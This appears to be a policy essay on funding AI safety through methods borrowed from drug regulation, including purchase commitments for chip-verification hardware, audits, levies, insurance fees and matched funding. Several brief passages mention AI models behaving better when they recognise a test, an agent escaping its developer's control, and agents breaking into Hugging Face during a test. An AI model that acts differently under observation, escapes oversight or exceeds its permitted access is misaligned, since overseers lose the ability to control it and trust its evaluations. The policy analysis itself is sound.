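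Congress renews the FDA's user fees every five years, after the agency and the industry have negotiated how much money the agency needs and how quickly it should work. The law sets a total, which the agency adjusts each year for inflation and workload. Application fees bring in a fifth of the total and yearly product fees bring in the rest, which keeps the agency's income fairly steady when few companies apply. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps taxpayer funding for the agency above a minimum, so that legislators cannot simply replace that funding with the industry's money.

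In the early 2020s, fees from the industries it regulates funded nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. The European Medicines Agency gets roughly nine-tenths of its income from fees.

User fees sped up drug approval by letting the FDA hire hundreds more reviewers. During the first decade of the fees, the typical time to approve a standard new drug fell from over two years to a little over one. Some of that improvement would probably have come anyway, because AIDS activists had already been pressing the agency to move faster, but it is hard to see how the FDA could have met its new deadlines without the extra staff.

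User fees create a risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The negotiations over fees are a more plausible route to capture than the fee itself, which gives the FDA no reason to approve a bad drug because a company pays the same amount whatever the decision. In the negotiations, the industry helps choose the agency's targets, and it most wants quick decisions. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend fee money on monitoring the safety of drugs after approval, although patients arguably needed that as much as faster reviews. The FDA is also in a weak position to refuse what the industry wants, because it would have to lay off staff if the fees lapsed.

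Deadlines could cause harm even if no official favoured the industry. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, the problem comes more from hurried reviews than from the source of the money, and an agency funded entirely by taxpayers would run the same risk under the same deadlines.

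## Which pharmaceutical methods carry over to AI safety

Drug companies pay for trials and regulators' fees because they expect to sell a drug. AI safety research often produces nothing comparable to sell, so a funding method that works in medicine may fail here. When it would fail is easiest to see from the perspective of the company that has to act on the promise of payment.

### Five conditions for a promise to work

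Suppose a company could develop a device that reports how a data centre is using its AI chips. Development would cost $40 million, and the company gives itself a 50 percent chance of success. A sponsor promises to buy 200,000 devices, which cost $200 each to make. If the company trusts the promise completely, it needs a price of $600 per device. The $400 margin on each device would total $80 million, and a 50 percent chance of earning that just covers the development cost.

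However, the company has several reasons to doubt that it will be paid. The sponsor may have written such a loose specification that it can reject any device it no longer wants. Even with a clear specification, an unreliable or biased tester might fail a device that works. New chips might make the device useless before it is ready, or the sponsor might run out of money. Suppose the company sees an 80 percent chance each of a fair test result, of the device still being useful and of the sponsor paying. Its overall chance of payment falls from 50 percent to about 26 percent, and the price it needs rises to about $980, even if it learns any bad news before it starts manufacturing.

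The price the company would accept also depends on whether anyone besides the sponsor wants the device. If data centres would buy another 200,000 at the same price, the company could spread its development cost over twice as many sales and accept about $590 each.

A promise of payment works best when the specification is written beforehand, both sides trust the test, the buyer wants the product for its own use, the product stays useful until delivery, and the sponsor will still pay years later. The pneumococcal contract met all five conditions. If one is missing, the sponsor has to offer more money, and if the company has almost no chance of being paid, no affordable sum is enough.

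### Why nobody can order "a solution to alignment"

The first two conditions rule out a contract for "a solution to alignment", which is what many donors would most like to buy. The contract would have to specify whose intentions a model should follow and what it should do when those intentions are unclear or harmful, and researchers disagree about both.

Suppose the parties settled on something simpler, such as a model that never deceives its users. No finite number of tests can confirm this. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the sponsor could be 95 percent confident only that the model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, which would still allow thousands of deceptions a day in a popular chatbot.

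The same calculation applies to drug trials, but a capable model, unlike a pill, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The judges also could not test a method on future models, and a billion-dollar prize has the same problem.

A contract doesn't have to name the final goal. Gavi's donors ordered a vaccine that met a technical specification, not an end to childhood pneumonia. *Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for regulating frontier AI, notes that the FDA had approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. A device that reads X-rays is much easier to specify than a general model. A safety funder could order a monitor that catches a stated share of planted lies, or a chip that can prove which country it is in.

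This is a good reply for individual products, but it doesn't settle whether enough narrow products would together make a model safe. Research on that question still needs grants. The table checks four possible purchases against the five conditions.

| Purchase | Specification | Trusted test | Buyer for its own use | Useful on delivery | Sponsor who will pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware that verifies chip use | Yes | Possible, but rivals must accept the tester | Some | Only if it fits new chips | Yes, if a fund holds the money |
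| Interpretability tool | For narrow tasks | For narrow tasks | Few so far | Doubtful | Yes, if a fund holds the money |
| Emergency service on a yearly fee | Yes | Drills, which may be too easy | Governments, data centres | With regular updates | Needs a long contract |
| Outside audit in Illinois | Of the procedure, not its quality | Weak | Developers, from 2028 | Yes, as it recurs yearly | The developer, by law |

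### Hardware that verifies how chips are used

Hardware that verifies how AI chips are used is the best candidate for a purchase commitment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a second processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and checks the chip owner's claims. It could confirm the chip's approximate location, or show that a training run stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such hardware among the few research directions that matter across every area it covers. One proposal is to commit to buying a set number of devices that let a data centre run models but not train them.

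A laboratory can check such a device's accuracy and power use against a written specification. Resistance to tampering is harder to check because it depends on the attacker, who might be a government. A contract could pay for several expert teams to attack the device for six months, and the buyer would accept it if they all failed. Passing wouldn't prove the device secure, but both sides could agree on the test in advance.

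They would also have to agree on the testers. CNAS (2024), an American security think tank, cites the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency presented as a security product although it had a back door for government officials. A Chinese data centre would have good reason to refuse a device that only an American agency had checked. If the device is meant to verify an agreement between the two countries, testers from both would need to examine its design.

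Some buyers want verification for their own reasons. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* lists developers who want others to believe their safety claims, data centres that want to show they keep customers' work confidential, and customers who want to be sure they get the model they paid for. It compares today's market to the used-car market before odometers. But these buyers need different features than a treaty inspector would, and most would probably choose a cheaper device that resists thieves rather than governments. Demand for the stronger version would come mainly from a treaty that nobody has signed, so its sponsor would be in much the same position as Frontier with carbon removal.

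Timing is also a problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and enclosure to existing chips would take one to three years. Making new chips with stronger security and replacing most of the old ones would take two to five. If a sponsor signs a contract now for a device that fits only one current chip, the device could therefore arrive when data centres are discarding that chip. The sponsor could specify how the device connects so that it also fits later chips, but chip designers would have to cooperate.

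Technical problems remain, so it makes sense to start with grants and promise purchases once a prototype works. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered such grants, and CNAS recommends that the American government fund the research directly.

Britain has already made an advance market commitment for AI hardware, though not for safety. The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) sets aside £150 million to buy new inference chips, which run models after training. According to an earlier report, *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, the government modelled the scheme on its Covid-19 vaccine purchases and will buy chips that meet set performance standards. A state-funded laboratory can test new chips on real workloads, and the government has a use for the chips it buys because they will go into a £750 million public supercomputer.

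The scheme meets the conditions well because speed is easy to measure and the government wants the chips soon. The scheme is over five times the size of the Alignment Project's first round, and it buys computing power that could serve capability research as easily as safety research. But a government could use the same kind of contract to buy chips that prove their location. The same plan puts £18 million into research on hardware security, which could help with the tampering problem.

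Philanthropists could make the purchase commitment instead of governments. The Center for Global Development article argues that they can more easily commit money beyond annual budgets and elections. None of the products on its $10 billion to $12 billion list is for AI safety, so a sponsor would also have to pay to design the contract.

### Interpretability tools

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that Congress fund interpretability through several methods, including advance market commitments. It also suggests that federal agencies act as "buyer of first resort" by purchasing tools before an ordinary market exists. It further suggests that agencies favour interpretable models when they buy AI for high-stakes work.

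Agencies would then need a way to rank models by interpretability. The memo concedes that this is currently difficult and that standard measures may be premature. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls present techniques inadequate for reliably verifying a model's inner workings to other parties. A general commitment to buy "interpretability" therefore lacks both an adequate specification and an adequate test.

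A narrower commitment could work. The sponsor might order a tool that finds hidden triggers like those in Jane Street's contest, and pay for each licence that a government agency uses. The sponsor should run the final test on new models, because a tool that finds only triggers its makers have already seen is not worth buying.

Even this product might not stay useful. The memo cites a 2025 projection by AI companies that reliably understanding a model's internals could take five to ten years. A contract of that length would have to cover models with designs nobody has thought of yet. A two-year commitment avoids this problem, but it mostly rewards teams whose tools are nearly finished, just as the pneumococcal commitment mostly rewarded vaccines that were nearly finished. For now, grants and small prizes suit most interpretability research better.

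### A yearly fee for a safeguard that is rarely needed

Some safety services have the same commercial problem as a new antibiotic, because most of their value comes from being available in case they are needed. Suppose a company spends $15 million a year to keep 30 engineers and special equipment ready to help any data centre isolate an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, and the chance that somebody needs the service in a given year is 1 percent. If the company charged only when called, it would have to charge $1.5 billion per call to break even on average. No data centre would agree to that price beforehand, and few investors would wait for a call.

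A government could instead pay the engineers a flat $15 million every year, much as the NHS pays fixed annual fees for two antibiotics. If an incident that would cause $10 billion of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the engineers could prevent half the damage, the expected benefit is $50 million a year. A flat fee also gives them no reason to raise false alarms.

The service is easy to specify. For example, the team might have to isolate an agent within an hour in four unannounced drills a year. It is less clear that the drills are a good test, because the organisers would use agents they were sure they could stop without the team's help, and a real escape might involve a more capable one. The NHS chose antibiotics that had already been tested in patients, and there is no equivalent of those trials here.

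Unlike an antibiotic's formula, which stays the same for decades, the engineers' methods would have to change with each generation of models, so the government should make each year's fee depend on passing new drills. It would also have to commit to the funding for long enough that people take the jobs. Britain's plans for a second Alignment Project round are uncertain, which makes such a commitment seem less likely.

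### Evidence before sale

All these proposals require someone to promise money because developers can sell a model without the product in question. In medicine, the law creates much of the demand. Javorsky's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* traces this to two drug disasters. In 1937, a badly prepared antibiotic poisoned over 100 Americans, many of them children, and no law had required its maker to test it. The next year, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children, mostly abroad, Congress also required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

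A drug company pays for evidence of safety even if it cares only about profit, because it cannot sell a drug without that evidence. AI developers face no such barrier, and this is the largest difference between the two industries. Patents, prizes and purchase commitments in medicine all reward companies for getting past the barrier.

#### What drug companies spend on safety

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Schons, a physician who has worked in clinical trials, estimates that quality and safety account for 50 to 90 percent of the cost of developing a drug, while AI companies spend only a low single-digit percentage of their costs on comparable work. He bases the first figure on a breakdown for a drug that costs about $1 billion to develop.

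| Item | Cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | $335m | Tests in people of both safety and effectiveness |
| Failed candidates | $330m | Drugs that companies abandon, mostly because they are unsafe or don't work |
| Work before human trials | $225m | Laboratory and animal studies, and early versions of the drug |
| Manufacturing | $100m | Roughly two-thirds quality control, one-third production |

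Counting everything except ordinary production as quality and safety gives about 96 percent, which is higher than Schons's upper figure. But much of that money goes to finding out whether the drug works. Phase 1 trials mainly look for a safe dose, and phase 4 trials monitor the drug after approval. By Schons's figures for individual trials, these two phases make up a little under half of direct trial costs. Adding quality control in manufacturing brings the total to roughly $220 million, or 22 percent, before any share of the animal studies. A defensible figure could lie almost anywhere between 22 and 96 percent, and Schons admits that the costs are hard to separate.

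Between a quarter and a half of each item is the return investors gave up while they waited, rather than spending on tests.

The AI figure is even weaker because it relies on unnamed industry insiders and an estimate that ChatGPT cost $100 million, of which a trivial amount went to safety. The two percentages also cover different kinds of testing. Schons includes tests of whether a drug works, but he doesn't seem to include developers' tests of a model's capabilities. Including those would raise the AI share.

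Even so, 22 percent would be several times a low single-digit share, so Schons is probably right that drug companies spend a much larger share of their budgets on safety than AI developers do. But the comparison cannot show how much AI developers should spend. He suggests about a dollar on testing for every ten on training, but that ratio doesn't follow from the drug figures.

#### What an approval rule would pay for

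If a government required developers to get approval before selling frontier models, they would have to pay for tests of dangerous abilities, attacks by outside experts, documentation and probably monitoring after release. Schons shows how expensive good evidence could be. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model. At $1 million per attempt, this would cost $3 billion, which is 100 times his figure for a comparable drug trial and more than all the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026.

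The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but teams with similar training try similar tricks, so 3,000 failures would prove less than the formula implies. Schons also guesses that only about 1,000 groups have resources at that level, so the developer would have to fund most of the teams itself. He proposes narrower models, such as one trained only on code, because each would need fewer kinds of test. That would be a large sacrifice for companies whose main product is a general model.

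An approval rule would also create a market for better tests. Suppose a new model would earn $300 million a month in profit and the required evidence takes four months to collect. A method that produced equally good evidence in two months would be worth up to $600 million to the developer, far more than any grant for safety research. The developer might keep the method secret to stay ahead of its rivals, so the regulator should publish any method it accepts.

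Early work on problems that the regulator cannot yet test for would remain unfunded, as would studies of how different companies' systems interact, because no developer would have to pay for either. Approval before sale also comes too late for dangers that arise during development, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. And Schons points out that drug trials test whether a drug harms patients, not whether someone could use it as a weapon, so medicine offers little guidance on misuse.

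The regulator would need trusted tests before it could start approving models. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, an account of a Washington conference that the research organisation FAR.AI ran in March, concludes that evaluations and standards are not keeping pace. *Certified Safe* supports approval regulation but sets out preparatory steps that governments should seriously pursue first. A government that skipped these steps could approve models using tests that are poor measures of safety, or refuse every model because no test was good enough.

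Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute and wants an FDA for AI, concedes that the expense of drug approval prices out many smaller companies. She also reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and partly blames regulators' growing fear of risk. Officials face public anger for approving a dangerous product, but usually not for delaying a good one.

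### Audit laws as a source of buyers

Illinois has adopted a weaker rule that still makes developers pay for outside scrutiny. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar laws without the audit requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois law with the European Union's audit rules for online platforms.

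From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, have yearly revenue above $500 million. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, which can leave out trade secrets and sensitive security details.

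The law creates buyers, which most safety products lack. If six developers each paid $3 million a year, the market would be worth $18 million a year, enough to employ about 55 people at the cost per researcher in the detector project. A foundation would then not need to promise to buy audits, and could do more good by paying for tools that auditors share. A tool that saved $500,000 on each audit would be worth up to $3 million a year to the six developers, enough to support a small software company but not a programme of basic research.

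An audit procedure is easy to specify, and the law lists what the report must contain. But readers may be unable to tell whether a clean report is the result of a careful developer or a careless auditor. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including compliance with a safety framework the developer wrote, but doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass every year.

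The developer also chooses its auditor, so although it cannot pay more for a good result, it can hire somebody else the next year. *Both eyes open* (2023), a theoretical study of private regulators that compete for AI companies' business, finds that the wrong incentives can keep good regulators out of the market, including incentives that set regulators and companies against each other. It favours rewards that account for the value of deterrence. A bonus for each fault found, for instance, would give an auditor nothing extra in a year when the prospect of an audit had made every developer behave. A flat fee avoids that problem, and having the state assign auditors would address the risk that a developer replaces one after a bad result.

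Supply is also uncertain. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, quoted in Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, said that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, but legislators still moved the start from 2027 to 2028. A large accounting firm can check whether a company followed its own procedures, but checking whether its tests for biological weapons were any good requires people who are scarce and expensive.

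The fines give developers little reason to take the duty seriously. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, and $3 million for each later one. A developer that ignored the law would mainly risk its reputation with customers and other governments.

### Vouchers and fees for an AI regulator

A priority review voucher would be worthless to an AI developer today because there is no review that a sponsor could promise to speed up. Illinois, for example, lets a company publish its safety report when it releases the model.

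If frontier models needed approval before release, a voucher for faster review could be valuable. For a model that earned $200 million a month in profit, skipping four months of review would be worth $800 million, more than twice the highest price anyone has paid for a drug voucher. A government could therefore offer an enormous reward for, say, a better test for deception without spending public money. But the winner would use or sell the voucher to speed up the review of a different frontier model, perhaps the most dangerous one yet, and the public would face a greater risk of a careless approval. A safer reward would be a place nearer the front of the queue to connect a data centre to the electricity grid, although others in the queue would have to wait longer.

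User fees carry over much more easily. They need only a regulator and companies that cannot legally operate without paying, with no product specification or sponsor. Illinois already has them. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. If the agency spends more than it collected, the developers make up the difference later.

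This arrangement avoids one weakness of the FDA's fees, since the developers don't negotiate targets with the agency every five years and have no review deadlines to ask for. But it has a new weakness because so few developers pay. If five paid equal shares, each would supply a fifth of the agency's budget, and the other four would have to pay more if one left the state. The Act also doesn't say whether the shares are equal or depend on revenue, which could matter a great deal to a company just above the $500 million threshold.

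The fees cover only the administration of the Act. They can pay for staff to read incident reports and audits, but probably not for research into better tests, even though the value of those audits depends on that research.

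## Charging developers through levies, insurance fees and matched funding

A state that bills developers for the cost of reading their safety reports could also bill them for research. New York will soon charge fees much like those in Illinois. According to a summary of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, large frontier developers must pay for a new oversight office in proportion to their size or share. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the law takes effect in January 2027. But these fees, too, are for supervision. A charge for research would be larger and would mostly benefit people other than the developers, so it needs a better justification than the cost of running an office.

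### Three ways to divide a bill

People who argue about sharing a cost usually say it should fall on those who create the risk, those who benefit, or those most able to pay. The table applies these three principles to a frontier developer, a small travel agency that uses the developer's model to handle bookings, and a retired teacher who never uses AI.

| Principle | Developer | Travel agency | Retired teacher |
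|---|---|---|---|
| Those who create the risk pay | Most of the bill | A little, for careless use | Nothing |
| Those who benefit pay | A share | A small share | A small sum, but the public together pays most |
| Those most able pay | A lot, if wealth counts; nothing, if only profit does | Little | Depends on her income |

The principles differ most on how much the teacher should pay. In the earlier example, a test for deception cost $10 million and was worth $3 million to each of five developers and $40 million to the public. If everyone paid in proportion to their benefit, the public would pay about $7.3 million. The teacher could reasonably object that she shouldn't have to pay for protection from a danger someone else created. Her objection is weaker if she also gains from AI, for instance through better medicines.

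Developers also benefit from the public's work. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describe AI as a public resource built on humanity's books, art, code and conversations. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* argues that a tax would partly compensate people whose work companies used without consent. These arguments support making developers pay the public, but they don't give a reason to spend the money on safety research.

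A developer's apparent ability to pay depends on whether a government measures its profit or its valuation. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Yet investors recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). A tax on profits would therefore collect nothing from Anthropic but would apply to a travel agency with $50,000 in profit.

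*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) gives a more practical reason to charge developers: they can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The travel agency can check a chatbot's answers but cannot retrain the model, and the teacher can do neither. This argument avoids the dispute over fairness, but it supports only a charge that a developer can reduce by being more careful.

### Chips, computing power or revenue

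The tax on AI chips that Jones discussed has the advantage that chips are physical objects with few sellers, so a tax office can count them. If annual sales were $200 billion, a 1 percent levy would raise $2 billion, slightly more than philanthropists expected to give to AI safety in 2026.

However, the levy would charge a hospital or a safety laboratory at the same rate as a company training a highly dangerous model. It would also not cover chips that companies already own, and it would not rise when better methods let a developer train a more capable model on the same chips.

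The hospital would not have to pay a levy on large training runs. Trout suggests measuring "effective compute", the number of calculations multiplied by a factor for how efficient the methods are. A government agency would have to estimate that factor and check developers' reports of what they had trained.

A commenter on the forum post *Data Taxation* argues that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds more risk than those that follow, so the charge should depend on how close a model is to the frontier. In the commenter's example, developers would pay only for models with at least 30 percent as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the leading model, and the charge would rise with each parameter above that threshold. If the leading model has 100 units of parameters, the developer of a 40-unit model would pay for 10 units, and the developer of a 130-unit model would pay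 for 100. Parameter counts are a poor measure of capability, but the rule could use effective compute instead.

Revenue is the easiest of the three to audit, and a revenue levy collects money even from companies that make losses. Its main gap is that it doesn't cover internal use, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

#### Bills and proposals in 2025 and 2026

American politicians have proposed several such charges, though mainly to deal with unemployment or the effects of data centres. In October 2025, Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* described Senator Mark Kelly's plan to spend some of the financial gains from AI on job programmes and energy infrastructure. The plan had no bill attached, but by the following summer there were several bills.

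| Proposal | Charge | Announced use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044 | From 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more | Creating jobs |
| Data Center Community Reinvestment Act, H.R. 10102 | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour for data centres above 1 megawatt | Public land, housing, waste clean-up, infrastructure |
| American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | Half of a company's stock, once its AI sales reach $200 million a year | Payments to citizens, health care, education, housing |

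Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that the tax rates in the first bill would rise with unemployment. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Rep. Casar's office says the company using the model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That purpose could be hard to prove, because a company can describe the same software as a way to cut staff or serve more customers.

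The proposed taxes could easily pay for safety research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested taxing revenue from the use of models at 3 percent and redistributing the proceeds. At that rate, Anthropic alone would have paid about $489 million on its $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026. The data centre bill's sponsor estimates that it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. But safety research would have to compete for the money with jobs and housing, which voters notice sooner.

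In 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed subsidizing developers instead of charging them, asking Congress for a 25 percent tax credit for AI security research. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reports that, to qualify, a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings. The group's *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) adds that it would also need a public policy on managing risk as models become more capable.

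The cost to taxpayers depends on whether the credit covers all the research or only the increase. Suppose a developer raises its spending from $100 million to $101 million. A 25% credit on the full amount would cost taxpayers $25.25 million for $1 million of additional research, while the same credit on the increase would cost $250,000. A developer that owes no income tax would gain little from either version for now, unless the government paid the credit in cash.

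### Who pays after prices change

The company that sends the money to the tax office can recover some of it by raising prices or paying its suppliers less. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a levy is

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1 percent. Suppose a government puts a $300 levy on a $30,000 chip while chip factories are running at full capacity. A 1 percent higher price would bring only 0.2 percent more chips to market, but buyers would order 0.8 percent fewer. Buyers would bear a fifth of the levy, or $60, and chip makers would bear the other $240. A few years later, when companies can build new factories, a 1 percent higher price might bring 3.2 percent more chips to market, and buyers would bear $240. These elasticities are only illustrative,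 and a dominant chip maker could pass on more or less of the levy than this calculation implies.

The same thing happens further down the chain. If every developer pays the levy, each can raise its prices with less risk of losing customers to the others. The travel agency may therefore end up paying a charge that legislators meant for developers, and the choice between the three principles matters less than it appeared to.

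Developers can also avoid a levy by moving the taxed activity abroad. They can put chips and data centres in another country, although a small charge is unlikely to make them do so. A levy of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would add about $8.8 million a year to the cost of running a 100-megawatt data centre constantly, and its chips probably cost billions. A charge on sales to domestic customers is harder to avoid, because a developer that moves its headquarters still wants those customers.

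Critics worry more about lost investment. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that Senator Mark Warner's plan to stop data centre owners from deducting equipment costs early would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05 percent. Despite the article's title, that loss is small relative to the revenue. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) argues that AI will create jobs by making goods cheaper, so governments should help workers retrain instead of slowing AI down. That argument addresses taxes meant to protect jobs and has little bearing on a 1 percent levy for research.

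### Discouraging risk or only raising money

Suppose a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million. The developer could halve that chance by spending $30 million on precautions. If the government charges a fee equal to the expected harm, the precautions cut the fee to $50 million and leave the developer $20 million better off. If it charges a flat $100 million, the precautions don't reduce the charge. Either charge might discourage the run, but only the fee based on expected harm gives the developer a financial reason to make it safer.

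Flat charges are common because they are simple. The American government used to charge nuclear power plants for indemnity cover at a fixed rate per unit of maximum output. Trout observes that this could influence how large a plant its owner built, but not how carefully anyone ran it. A levy on chips has the same limitation.

A charge that discourages risk raises less money over time. In the example, revenue from the fee halves as soon as the developer takes precautions, and a laboratory that depended on it would have to dismiss staff because the policy had worked. A low flat levy on chips or revenue is therefore better for research that needs steady funding. A government that also wants to change developers' behaviour needs a separate charge based on risk, and it has no reason to set the two at the same level.

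### Sharing profits that may come too late

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020. AI companies that adopt it promise to donate much of their profits to good causes if those profits become extremely large. Companies give up little today because most expect never to earn such profits.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examine whether the promise would make companies more careful. In their model, companies race to build a transformative AI system, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The result depends on how far the most capable company is ahead and how much companies dislike losing to one another. If everyone knows everyone's capabilities, the winner chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

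safety = lead ÷ enmity

Safety is the chance of avoiding disaster. Enmity is 1 if companies think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, and 0 if they don't mind losing. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75 percent.

A Windfall Clause makes losing less painful because the winner gives away part of the prize. It multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τ × d)

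where τ is the share of the prize that companies pledge and d measures how much they dislike the causes that receive it. If d is 0.2, pledging half the prize lowers enmity to 0.44 and the chance of disaster to 55 percent. Pledging 80 percent lowers enmity to 0.19, less than the leader's advantage, and the winner takes every precaution.

Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from joining, especially when the race is most dangerous. They suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company is bound alone. But they assume in their model that the winner pays, and they acknowledge that a company with such a powerful system might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

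None of this safety comes from research funded by the donations. The winner donates only after building the system, and in the model donates nothing if the system causes a disaster. A Windfall Clause might therefore reduce racing, but it is a poor way to pay for research that has to happen before the system is built.

A foundation could try to sell the pledge to investors for cash now. If the pledge had a 10 percent chance of paying $10 billion in ten years, it would be worth about $386 million to an investor who wanted a 10 percent annual return, and about $73 million to one who wanted 30 percent. An investor who feared that the company would break its promise would pay less.

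The Sanders bill avoids the delay by taking shares in companies before the profits arrive. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion, so selling a tiny fraction of it each year could pay for a large research programme. But a company just below the $200 million sales threshold would have a strong reason to stop growing, because one more contract could cost its shareholders half the company. Senator Angus King also argues in Chalfant (2026), *Government stakes in AI*, that the government would have a conflict of interest whenever a regulation reduced the value of its shares. For example, the treasury would lose money if a safety regulator delayed a model for six months.

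### The state as insurer

Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would collect money from developers before a disaster, because a developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns. Any developer training a model above a set level of effective compute would have to buy insurance from the government and pay a fee for each training run, with higher fees for more dangerous runs.

A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its probability in a survey. The survey would probably take place once a year, and only developers that had taken part could train new frontier models. Respondents would earn payments under the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which they give their own answer and predict what others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted.

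Suppose 40 percent of respondents say that a certain run has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing disaster, although the typical prediction was that 25 percent would. Their score is the natural logarithm of 40/25, or 0.47. The other 60 percent, whose predicted share was 75 percent, score the logarithm of 60/75, or −0.22. A person who sincerely thinks the risk is high will tend to take their own view as evidence that others share it, and so will expect the group to underestimate how common that answer is. An honest answer therefore has the highest expected score, provided most other people are honest.

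Because each developer still wants a low fee, Trout would ignore a developer's answers about risk when calculating that developer's fee, and would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. Each developer could then affect only its rivals' fees, which it would rather see go up. Developers could still lower everyone's fee by all agreeing to understate the risk, so the plan includes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

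The survey method rewards people for reporting what they believe, but honest answers can still be wrong if nobody knows the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Trout says that existing studies support the method but that it needs more testing.

The fee may also give developers less incentive to be careful than he intends. He recommends basing it on effective compute, and his sample survey question asks how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount. If every question took that form, careful and reckless developers would pay the same for equally large runs, much as nuclear plants did. The survey would also have to ask about each developer's precautions, which many of the experts would know little about.

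The programme could not truly insure against the worst disasters, because a government cannot compensate people after an existential catastrophe. Trout accepts this and also describes the fee as a Pigouvian tax, a tax equal to the harm an activity imposes on others. The fee can still be worthwhile if it makes developers more careful or pays for useful research.

### Matching contributions by the square of their roots

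Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research that developers help choose. They would contribute to the projects they wanted, and the government would add money through quadratic financing, a formula that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019:

project funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Each c is one contributor's payment in millions of pounds. If four developers give £1 million each, the square roots add up to 4 and the project receives 4 squared, or £16 million, of which the government supplies £12 million. If one developer gives £4 million, the square root is 2 and the project receives £4 million, with nothing from the government. Ordinary pound-for-pound matching would give both projects £8 million.

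The formula favours broad support because each contributor to a shared project has a reason to give too little. Once four developers have given £1 million each, an extra £1 from any of them adds £4 to the project, so a developer will give more as long as each pound of research is worth at least 25p to it. When the last pound is worth 25p to each of the four, it is worth £1 to them together, which is what it costs. This meets Samuelson's condition, and the government doesn't have to ask what the research is worth to anyone.

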